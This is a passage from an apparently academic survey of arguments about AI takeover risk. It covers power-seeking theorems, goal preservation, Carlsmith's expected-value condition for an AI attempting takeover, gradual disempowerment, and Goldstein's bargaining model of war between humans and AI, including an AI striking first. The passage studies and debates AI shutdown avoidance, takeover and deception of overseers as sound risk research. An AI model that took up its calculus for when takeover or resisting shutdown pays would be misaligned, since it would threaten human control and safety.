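Turner and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Suppose the possibilities open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open to it after a second, and the agent can't reach the states involved in any other way. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many relabellings of the rewards as the second. Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as the best reward an agent could get from a state onwards, averaged over the rewards it might have. If each reward in the small case is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of the three occupations is worth 0.75 on average, and being off is worth 0.5. So the AI has more power,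 in this sense, if it stays on.

The result describes a pattern across many possible goals. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online explainer, warns that the result doesn't show when you should seek power for your own goals. For example, an AI that most wants to be off will switch itself off, no matter how many other goals would have made it stay on.

The theorem does not concern harm to humans. An AI that sorts parcels, plays chess or writes poems harms nobody. If we replaced chess with taking over the world, the AI would still avoid shutdown three times in four, but it would take over the world only one time in four, as often as it would switch itself off. To conclude that an AI that avoids shutdown would also disempower humanity, we need to know what people would do to an AI that refused to switch off, and what it would do to them in return. Turner and colleagues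 suggest that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they offer this as a conjecture.

Thorstad shows how much the theorem depends on the way we count states. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an AI can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. If we add Dreamland to the small case and give it nine states, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland three times in four, so the AI goes there that often. If a real AI would do this, we could make it safe by offering it Dreamland. If it would instead treat different ways of counting sheep as much the same, we can't predict what it will do just by counting states, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

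A defender of the theorem could reply that most goals we might give an AI are about the outside world. For such goals, Dreamland and being off are nearly the same outcome, whereas an AI that stays on can bring about many different outcomes.

This reply is fair, but it depends on an assumption about the AI's goals, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to hold without one.

The range of goals an AI could have may not show which goals a real one is likely to have. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of options, most ways of shuffling his preferences would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out as he did, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his preferences at random. The researcher Ben Garfinkel similarly points out that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car,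 but that this is no reason to expect a car not to work.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that these theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that designers can hardly influence, through training, which goals an AI ends up with. If that is right, counting possible goals is a crude but reasonable way to guess at the actual ones. But the argument then depends mostly on the claim about training, which the theorems can't support.

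### What would an agent with random desires do?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the pessimists' view of goals for the sake of argument and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who is perfectly rational in pursuing her desires. We know nothing about those desires, so we treat them as a random draw from all possible desires.

Sia's desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. If Sia faces a single choice between any two options with different expected results, she is equally likely to prefer either.

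With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible results, and averages tend to fall near the middle, so a gamble is less likely to be the best option (or the worst). If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread in an option's value is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

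where the p's are the probabilities of its possible results. This comes to 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely results. In Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that none of three options can have less than a 25% chance, provided that Sia can care about which option she took as well as what came of it. So none can have more than a 50% chance either.

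Sia also tends to keep her options open. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day nine times in ten.

The last bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose that she can choose either a or b if she keeps them, but will certainly choose a if she changes them. The possible results are a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with her new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three. This supports Bostrom's claim that agents tend to preserve their goals, but Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list.

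None of these biases is obviously bad for us. The world might be more predictable without humans, but a plan to exterminate them could depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict. Killing everyone might protect Sia's future choices, or it might leave her with fewer, because other agents keep presenting her with new ones. A bias toward further choices also differs from a desire to survive. Gallow imagines offering Sia either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette after which, if she lives, she gets the same choice again. Since only roulette can lead to more choices, Sia is more likely to play it.

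Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either. Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do it.

If Sia had just two options, and one was to exterminate us, she would have a 50% chance of choosing it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney remarks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's argument undermines the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but a risk far below 50% would still be alarming.

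Gallow's conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the numbers are independent, so that knowing how much Sia values a world with a billion paperclips gives us no information about how much she values a world with a billion and one. Real goals value similar outcomes in related ways. An AI that wants digits of pi, for example, will generally prefer more digits to fewer, so it will have a use for computers in a great many situations. Gallow's random desires mostly lack the patterns that make resources useful.

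We may not need to know how common different desires are to show that an AI would have a reason to avoid being shut down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, in reply to Gallow, that if a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that is shut down too early is by definition less successful. This is true, but it shows only that the agent loses something by being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve all its goals taken together. An AI that wants to finish a report and also wants to obey its owners loses something if they switch it off halfway through, but it may lose more if it resists.

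### Would an AI have to protect its goals?

Some philosophers doubt even that a rational agent must keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent which abandons a goal never fails to do what its current goals require, because it can pursue the goal until it abandons it, and after that the goal is no longer its own.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint it. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any of her goals when she leaves it half finished.

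The obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she wants a blue wall, knows she won't get one unless she presses the button, and doesn't press it. Southan and his co-authors answer that while she still has the goal, she can't have failed to achieve it by abandoning it. But an agent can be irrational before it fails. Someone who burns her only ticket on the morning of a concert she wants to hear is irrational that morning, even though she doesn't miss anything until the evening.

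Whether an AI would try to keep its present goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer judges the whole future by its present goal, so it will avoid changing that goal. Another AI might judge each day by the goal it has on that day. It would have no reason to keep its present goal, and might do best by switching to one that is very easy to satisfy.

In an online discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal is usually rational and denied only that it is required. He also found it plausible that developers will build AIs that protect their goals for other reasons. That concession matters more for safety than the dispute about Marian, because an AI that chooses to protect its goals will be just as hard to correct as one that is rationally required to.

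### When does an agent want more power?

Tarsney tries to save what is true in the idea that power is useful for nearly everything. He defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. His agents also have random goals. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

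If such an agent must choose between two positions, and one lets it do everything the other does and more, it is more likely than not to choose that one. If the extra abilities extend in every direction, as they might with more money or energy, it is certain to choose it. Tarsney also relabels outcomes to compare positions that give an agent power over different ones.

| How the more powerful position compares with the other | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
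|---|---|
| It includes everything in the other, and more | More than 50% |
| It extends beyond the other in every direction | 100% |
| It includes more once we relabel the outcomes | At least 50% |
| It extends further in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | More than 50% |

Survival roughly fits the first row. An agent usually loses no options by staying alive, because it can get the same result as a dead agent by doing nothing. Gallow objected that some definitions make the value of power trivial, since any ability is worth having if the agent gives up nothing to get it, including the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would give something up for power. An agent with any preferences at all will accept some small risk to reach a position that is better in every direction.

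Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability often means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and each of the others then has a one in three chance. In the other position, it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to a half, and each of the others then has a one in six chance.

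An agent that finds only one outcome bad does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out and be certain of a good one. In the second position, it would get a good outcome five times in six. An agent that finds only one outcome good does better in the second position, where it gets that outcome half the time, compared with one time in three in the first. Neither position is simply more powerful, and we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about what it wants.

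This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Nothing would put it in a better position to achieve its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power and seeking more is risky, we may learn little about what AIs will do from the fact that power is useful.

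One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. They then compete for relative power, and one may try to disempower the others without wishing them any harm. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens.

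### When would a takeover be worth attempting?

Carlsmith has since set out what an AI would need, besides a use for power, for an attempt to take over the world to be rational. It must be able to make and carry out complicated plans, and must consider takeover as one of its options. It must also care about results in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to help it achieve them. An AI that only wants to fetch somebody a coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer than that. Carlsmith considers this requirement for long-term goals a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. Companies will want AIs that can work towards next year's profits, but an AI can do that without caring about the entire future.

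The AI must then expect to do better by attempting a takeover than by behaving itself. We can write this roughly as

p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > B

where p is the chance that the takeover succeeds, S and F are what success and failure are worth to the AI, and B is the value of its best peaceful alternative. I stands for its inhibitions, meaning how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

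Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and peaceful work at 90. Without inhibitions, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If its inhibitions subtract 5 from the value of trying, it needs a chance above 95%. It also needs more than 95% if it has no inhibitions but failure is worth −100, perhaps because people would replace it with an AI that works against its goals. But if peaceful work is worth only 10 and failure 0, an AI without inhibitions should try if its chance is above 10%.

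If takeover is easy, the chance of success is close to 100%, and the AI has many ways to take over. If it objects to killing people, it can look for a method that doesn't involve killing, or that doesn't count as killing by its own definition. With p near 1 and I near 0, almost any AI that prefers ruling the world to its best peaceful alternative will try to take over, even if the difference between S and B is small.

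Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on this assumption. Writers often move quickly from an AI having goals to it trying to take over the world, without asking what it would lose by failing or how well it could do peacefully. He thinks his own 2021 report was somewhat guilty of this. If an AI can take over only by a few particular methods, such as hacking data centres or deceiving its developers, then fairly crude inhibitions against hacking and deception might be enough to stop it. He considers it an open question whether developers can reliably instil even those.

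## Is ordinary competition between humans and AI enough?

Bostrom and Carlsmith both expect catastrophe to come from AI systems that seek power over humanity. But firms drive each other out of business, and states take each other's territory, without anyone trying to rule the world. AI systems may come to compete with people in the same way. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues build a case for existential risk that relies heavily on this kind of competition. They think millions of AIs of roughly human ability could be dangerous enough if they controlled large parts of the economy and the world's weapons, so their case doesn't require a superintelligence. It also doesn't require an open-ended goal like making paperclips.

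They start by asking how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. Extremely powerful AI may be too difficult to build, or humanity may ban it. If it is built, its goals may give it no reason to destroy us, or we may be able to detect and disable any AI that has such a reason. Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these safeguards fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of working, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should put the risk at 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% each the risk is one in ten thousand, and at 10% each it is about 66%.

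### Would we get an AI that leaves us alone?

An AI with no reason to destroy us would be enough to meet the safeguard that depends on the AI's goals. Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that we would get such an AI, even though this seems easy.

One reason is that companies will want AI workers that side with them against competitors, so an AI's goals won't be drawn at random, as those of Gallow's Sia are. This is plausible, but an AI that wants one carmaker to outsell another is siding with some people against others, which isn't a conflict with humanity as a whole. It also has a reason to keep its customers alive, at least as long as they are people.

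They also expect humans and AI to compete for control and for scarce resources, especially the energy and materials that computing requires.

The most original reason is that developers who built a harmless but useless AI would try again. Suppose a company builds a brilliant AI that flies off into space and never bothers anyone. The company has spent a fortune and has nothing to sell, so it keeps working until it has an AI it can use. Since the first AI did no damage, nobody has a new reason to stop. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that AI indifference, in their sense, is not a stable outcome.

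However, the company rejects this AI because it is useless, not because it is harmless. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, points out that developers have a much stronger incentive to avoid building an AI that wants to destroy humanity. A company would gladly use an AI that did its accounts and never hurt anyone. So this selection pressure makes AIs likely to stay on Earth, where they use the same resources as we do and we try to control them, but it doesn't favour dangerous goals.

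Cappelen and colleagues make a better argument of this kind when they discuss oversight. If developers had an AI perfectly under control, they could probably make it much more powerful by giving up a little of that control, and in the long run they might be unable to resist. As long as their systems are safe, they also have little reason not to build stronger ones. This pressure makes AI more dangerous because it loosens human control, but it doesn't make AI hostile.

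Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that current training methods can give AIs the right goals. They mainly criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers adjust the model towards those choices. Svarc finds the evidence thin. About half the failures in a list that they cite from Google DeepMind, an AI company, are older than this method. In another of their sources, a language model learned to ask at least one question before doing a sum, even when it already had all the numbers, which is annoying but far from an extinction risk. In their reply to critics, they point to newer experiments in which leading models deceived the people overseeing them.

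### Does conflict lead to destruction?

Svarc's main objection is that even a serious conflict needn't end in destruction. Nation-states plan for decades ahead, put their own citizens first and often clash with foreigners, so they meet both conditions that are supposed to make AI workers dangerous. Nobody would conclude from this alone that states will destroy humanity. An argument for that conclusion would have to involve nuclear weapons and the people who control them. Svarc accepts that such an argument might be possible, but finds no comparable mechanism for destruction in the case against AI.

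The usefulness of power isn't enough to show that competition would lead an AI to destroy humanity, since an agent can find power useful without pursuing it at any cost. Cappelen and colleagues note that more capable agents tend to use more resources. Svarc answers that such agents may also have more varied goals, which could include avoiding violence or deferring to people. The argument would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power, even if this destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't defend this claim, which is close to what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit.

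Cappelen and colleagues agree with much of this. They reply that they meant to prove only that we shouldn't be too confident that AI's goals will be safe, not that those goals will be dangerous. They also explain why AI might be more dangerous than a foreign state.

States keep the peace partly by deterrence, because each fears the damage the other could do. That works only if their power is roughly comparable, and we may have no way to deter AIs that are vastly more powerful than us. Other things can also protect the weak. Luxembourg couldn't deter any of its neighbours by itself, yet none of them is about to invade. But Germany occupied it in both world wars, largely because it was on the way to France. A country that can't deter its neighbours depends on their scruples, on its allies, or on having nothing that anyone wants.

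The point about deterrence is a good one, but it makes the argument more like Bostrom's. We might well be able to deter millions of human-level AIs, because they need power stations and chip factories that we could destroy. If the AIs are so strong that nothing we do can hurt them, the argument depends on overwhelming power, as Bostrom's does, and ordinary competition no longer explains most of the risk.

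Cappelen and colleagues also stress that they are considering thousands of years, over which small risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand every year, we would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding it for 3,000 years. But risks add up like this only if each year brings a new one that is largely independent of the last. An AI that firmly objects to killing people doesn't pose a new, independent risk each year. New AIs with new goals might keep arriving, which would make the calculation more reasonable. Even so, a long period doesn't explain why a conflict would become deadly. As Cappelen and colleagues say in their reply, nation-states might cause an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years too.

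The last part of their answer is about how we treat AI. People might keep destroying AIs and replacing them with better ones, take everything their work produces, and frustrate most of their goals. Even a moderate desire to survive could then be a reason to fight. Cappelen and colleagues divide the resulting risk into the chance that an AI seeks power and survival, the chance that we treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both are true. Multiplying invented figures of 50%, 40% and 20% gives a risk of 4%. They say that, for their purposes, this only needs to lower the chance that AI's goals will keep us safe by a few percentage points.

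How much those points matter depends on the other safeguards. For someone who gives all four a 50% chance, taking four points off this one raises the risk of destruction from 6.25% to 6.75%. For someone who gives them all 90%, it raises the risk by 40%, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 in 10,000.

The argument about harsh treatment is the most useful part of the reply, because it comes closest to the mechanism that Svarc asked for. It explains why an AI that wants only to survive and carry on with its work might risk a war. It also implies that we could reduce the danger by treating AIs better, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest treating them as partners and giving them rights. Whether an AI with a grievance would fight depends on what deals the two sides could make and trust, which Goldstein has studied elsewhere with a model of bargaining.

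Svarc is therefore right that a conflict of goals isn't enough to cause destruction, and little in the reply contradicts this. But the reply does show that peace between states is weak evidence that AIs would leave us alone, since much of that peace depends on a balance of power that we might not have with AIs.

Competition among AIs could even protect us. Suppose half of all superintelligent AIs care about human welfare. If there is only one superintelligence, we have a 50% chance of losing everything. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the friendly half should get about half of all resources, and most people would prefer that to the gamble. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model like this, but they don't rely on it. The AIs might fight, the unfriendly ones might be able to kill us anyway, and the friendly ones might get less than half of the resources because the extra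 effort of making them friendly leaves them less capable.

### Could people lose control without a fight?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever fights anyone or tries to gain power, because economies and governments would stop needing people.

Markets and governments serve people partly because people shop and vote, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that both depend on human work. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and you can afford it because somebody pays you. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of the country's output for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do others. If AI becomes better and cheaper than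 people at almost everything, most of that money will stop going to workers, and firms will have less reason to make what workers want.

Competition could push people out of important decisions without anyone planning it. Suppose one company has people choose its investments and suppliers, while a rival leaves these decisions to faster and better AI. The rival makes more money and attracts more investors, so the cautious company has to copy it or shrink. Young people stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes the AI harder to do without. Governments are under similar pressure, because a country that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't.

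All this could happen while people become richer. In an invented example, companies run by people make up 99% of an economy and grow by 5% a year, while companies run by AI make up 1% and grow by 20%. The AI-run part becomes the larger one after about 35 years and makes up 99% of the economy after 69. By then, the human-run part has grown to 29 times its original size. If the population hasn't changed, people are far better off, but they have very little influence over what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

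In what they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs. This could happen because the supply of land doesn't grow with the economy. If both parts of the invented economy spend the same share of their income on land, people can afford 99% of it at the start but only 1% after 69 years. They might then have advanced gadgets but too little farmland to feed themselves. The AI-run companies could cause this by outbidding people for land, without wanting anyone to starve.

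This example assumes that people own no part of the AI-run companies and that governments don't redistribute the profits. Otherwise, people could keep a large share of the new wealth, as Kulveit and colleagues accept. But people would then depend on the state to protect their shares or pay their benefits, and the state would have less reason to care what they think.

States have always needed people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order or join a revolt. AI could do all of this work, and AI police might never refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on income such as oil money instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't show that a state relying on AI would inevitably become less responsive. Norway was a democracy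 when it found oil and still is one, so good institutions can survive a large income from oil. But Norway still needs Norwegians to do most of its work, and a state that relied on AI might not need its citizens in this way.

The economic part of the argument also helps settle a disagreement about futures in which people are very poor. Kate Vredenburgh, another commentator on *AI Survival Stories*, suggests that a world where competition with AI leaves people with extremely low well-being should count as an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AIs in control of the world would seemingly have to intend this outcome, and that if competition pushed people to bare subsistence, it would probably push them below it. But a market can make people very poor without anyone intending it. How poor they become depends on prices and on what they own, so they could end up above or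 below subsistence.

This account requires less of AI than any of the others. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asks. Competition between companies and between states, and so mostly between people, drives the process. People lose out because their work is no longer worth much. A comparative conflict between humans and AI arises only later, when AI-run companies can make better use of the land and energy that people need.

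Losing control to AI is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible reason why we could lose these options for good. In the past, even terrible regimes depended on people and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs. A state that runs on AI might not depend on people in this way. Nobody has observed such a state, so this is still an argument about what could happen.

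### Could many small problems add up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risks, in which smaller problems gradually wear down society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots break out. People no longer trust their governments or each other enough to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario involves a lot of human hostility, but it doesn't require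 any AI to want these outcomes.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that they were much less connected than ours, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered. People live in many different places and conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how things could get very bad, but it is less convincing about why they would stay that way.

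The scenario does show how hard such a danger could be to foresee. Vredenburgh compares it to a financial crisis. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles didn't lead to stricter rules. The system looked healthy until it was close to breaking. Cappelen and colleagues hope that a serious AI accident might persuade the world to ban dangerous AI, but a risk that builds up like this may not produce a clear accident until it is too late.

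### Wouldn't people stop it?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts leave out social conflict and resistance. They describe many ways one problem makes another worse, but hardly any ways people notice a problem and push back. Jedlička also points out that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of AI could lead to mass movements and new laws long before AI has taken most people's jobs. The future might then change direction several times instead of getting steadily worse.

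Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people may notice what is happening and still be unable to stop it. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising. A country that restricts AI may become poorer and weaker than those that don't. If citizens ask the state to protect them from AI companies, they give more power to a state that is becoming less dependent on its citizens.

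This reply has some historical support. Cappelen and colleagues, discussing whether mass unemployment could lead to a ban on AI, say they know of no good example of workers' protests permanently ending automation in an industry. The Luddites in England failed to stop the textile machines. The closest to a success they mention is in New Jersey, where an old law inspired partly by worries about automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. They add that protests don't cross borders easily, and that American workers have little influence over AI policy in China.

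Vredenburgh also points out that a precautionary principle might never forbid any individual AI system, even if together they are very dangerous. The principle, which governments sometimes follow, tells them to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm, but each new system adds only a little to the total risk and may bring large benefits. Cappelen and colleagues respond that a sensible government would also consider how each step makes the later ones harder to avoid, and that at some point the risk would be high enough for the principle to apply. They agree that this would be much harder to do in practice than to describe.

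Jedlička is surely right that people will resist. But the resistance has to succeed in most of the powerful countries while strikes, votes and taxes still matter. At that stage, AI may be making most people better off. In the hypothetical economy above, people still run about half of everything after 35 years and are more than five times as rich as at the start. Few of them may feel the need to insist on keeping control, even though it would be a good time to do so.

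## When would a conflict of goals turn violent?

People can resist an AI without going to war with it, because two sides that want the same thing can divide it. Both usually do better that way, since a war destroys some of what they are fighting over. This is a problem for the view that a conflict of goals will end in catastrophe. If an AI has no wish to hurt us and would lose something by fighting, both sides should prefer a deal.

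States face the same choice, and they sometimes go to war anyway. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained how this can happen even when both governments are rational and would rather avoid war. Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He concludes that much of what keeps the peace between states could be missing between humans and AIs, even if the AIs only want resources for their own goals.

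Goldstein is concerned with AIs whose power roughly matches ours. Much weaker AIs pose little threat, and he accepts that the model doesn't apply to much stronger ones, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. Many copies of one system could fight a war together without a government, and so could scattered AIs in a guerrilla campaign inside a human state.

### What would both sides prefer to war?

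Suppose A and B have a pot of resources worth 1. They can agree on a division, or they can fight. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share d of the pot. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A on average and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. So A will accept any share of at least

p(1 − d)

and B will let A have at most

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The divisions between these two limits make up the bargaining range. If the sides are equally strong and war destroys a fifth of the pot (p = 0.5 and d = 0.2), A accepts 0.4 or more and B concedes up to 0.6. The range is always d wide because the two sides are in effect sharing what the war would have destroyed, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

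Neither formula includes how much the two sides' values differ. A and B could be neighbours who agree about everything except who owns a field, or a human government and an AI that wants only paperclips. Even hostility wouldn't rule out a deal. If the AI counted each unit in human hands as half a unit lost, like the hostile AI in the earlier toy model, its minimum acceptable share would rise from 0.4 to about 0.47. That would shrink the range of possible deals by a third but still leave many divisions that both sides prefer to war.

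So if a conflict of goals turns violent, something else must have gone wrong.

### What if the two sides disagree about who would win?

Suppose an AI puts its chance of victory at 0.8, while humans put the AI's chance at 0.5. The AI demands at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pot. Humans expect to get 0.4 by fighting, so they concede at most 0.6. No division satisfies both, and they fight. (These numbers, like the others used below with the bargaining model, are only illustrations.)

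A deal is possible unless the AI's estimate of its chances of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2), that limit is 0.25, so the gap of 0.3 in the example is too large. If war would destroy half the pot, the limit would be 1, and no disagreement could prevent a deal. Disagreement also doesn't prevent a deal when both sides are pessimistic about their own chances. If the AI gave itself a 0.5 chance of winning and humans gave it 0.8, both sides would accept any deal that gave the AI between 0.4 and 0.84 of the pot.

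Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. We have no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Biological weapons may do nothing to software. An AI that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere.

These reasons show that both sides would be guessing, but if they know that, their guesses might still be similar. Goldstein recognises this gap and gives some reasons the guesses might differ. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffs work better when nobody knows the truth.

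His most convincing reason is that humans may be overconfident. People who think of an AI as a tool may not believe it could fight them at all, which amounts to putting their own chance of winning at 1. In the example, they would then concede no more than 0.2, and an AI that put its own chance of winning above 0.25 would rather fight.

An AI in this position would want to prove its strength, but saying it was strong wouldn't be enough, because a weak AI would say the same. The best proof might also weaken the AI. If it showed that it knew a secret way into a military network, humans would close that route. People can do a lot about this cause of war before any conflict begins. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, war games, and research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system.

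### Why might humans attack an AI that has done nothing wrong?

A deal can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong each one is, if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot of 1 in each of two rounds. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the first round, but only a 0.1 chance in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first round gets both pots, minus the fifth that the war destroys.

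War now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first round. In the second round, fighting would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to them, so they would have to accept an offer of 0.08 from the AI. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08, less than war, so humans attack.

The AI would make concessions to prevent this, because a war now is worth only 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48 to it. It could offer humans the whole first pot and 0.2 of the second. Both sides would prefer that to war, since humans would get 1.2 and the AI 0.8. But in the second round, humans will be too weak to hold the AI to its promise, and it can cut the 0.2 to 0.08. Humans therefore can't trust the AI to keep the deal, which is known as a commitment problem.

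An AI that put significant weight on keeping its promises would solve the problem, even if it cared nothing for human welfare, but only if humans could tell it apart from an AI that was lying. That is difficult for the reasons Bostrom gave when he described the treacherous turn.

Historians have long blamed wars on this kind of fear. Thucydides wrote that Sparta went to war because Athens was growing more powerful. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. In the example humans start the war, but Goldstein points out that an AI that expects such an attack may strike first. Either side could attack without hating the other or wanting more than it has now.

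Not every change in power leads to war. If humans got the whole first pot, they would keep the peace as long as they expected their chance of winning in the second round to be above 0.15. Goldstein cites a later finding by Fearon that rational rivals may be able to keep bargaining if power shifts continuously. A sudden jump is more dangerous, and Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large or sudden gains from AI: more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AIs increasingly help to build better AIs.

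The length of the future matters too. Suppose there were ten pots instead of two, and humans' chance of winning a war fell to 0.1 after the first round. Peace would be worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.72 to them. War now would be worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4, even if their chance of winning were only 0.3. People who believed control of the whole future was at stake could therefore be willing to start a war they would probably lose.

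In practice, humanity would struggle to start such a war because it doesn't act as one side. An attack on AI would mean closing data centres that belong to companies and support whole economies, and the owners would object. But if humans don't attack in the two-round example, their share falls from 100% to 8%. An AI could therefore disempower humanity without violence, by renegotiating as it grew stronger.

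Some deals are hard to make because what the two sides are dividing is itself a source of power. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. Goldstein thinks an off-switch for AI would be similar, because an AI that let humans install one would be weaker in every later negotiation. Letting an AI improve itself raises the same problem for humans, since even a limited right to do so would give the AI some extra power to demand more.

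### Would a war stay limited?

Most wars between states don't end with one side exterminating the other. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in Korea without invading each other's territory. Armies often spare civilians, and no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AIs would have fewer limits. He illustrates the choice with these payoffs:

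| | The other side limits the war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You limit the war | 0.4 each | You get 0, they get 0.3 |
| You fight a total war | You get 0.3, they get 0 | 0.1 each |

Both sides do best if both limit the war. But a side that limits the war while the other doesn't will lose everything, so with these payoffs, limiting it makes sense only if a side thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides limit the war, and in the other, neither does.

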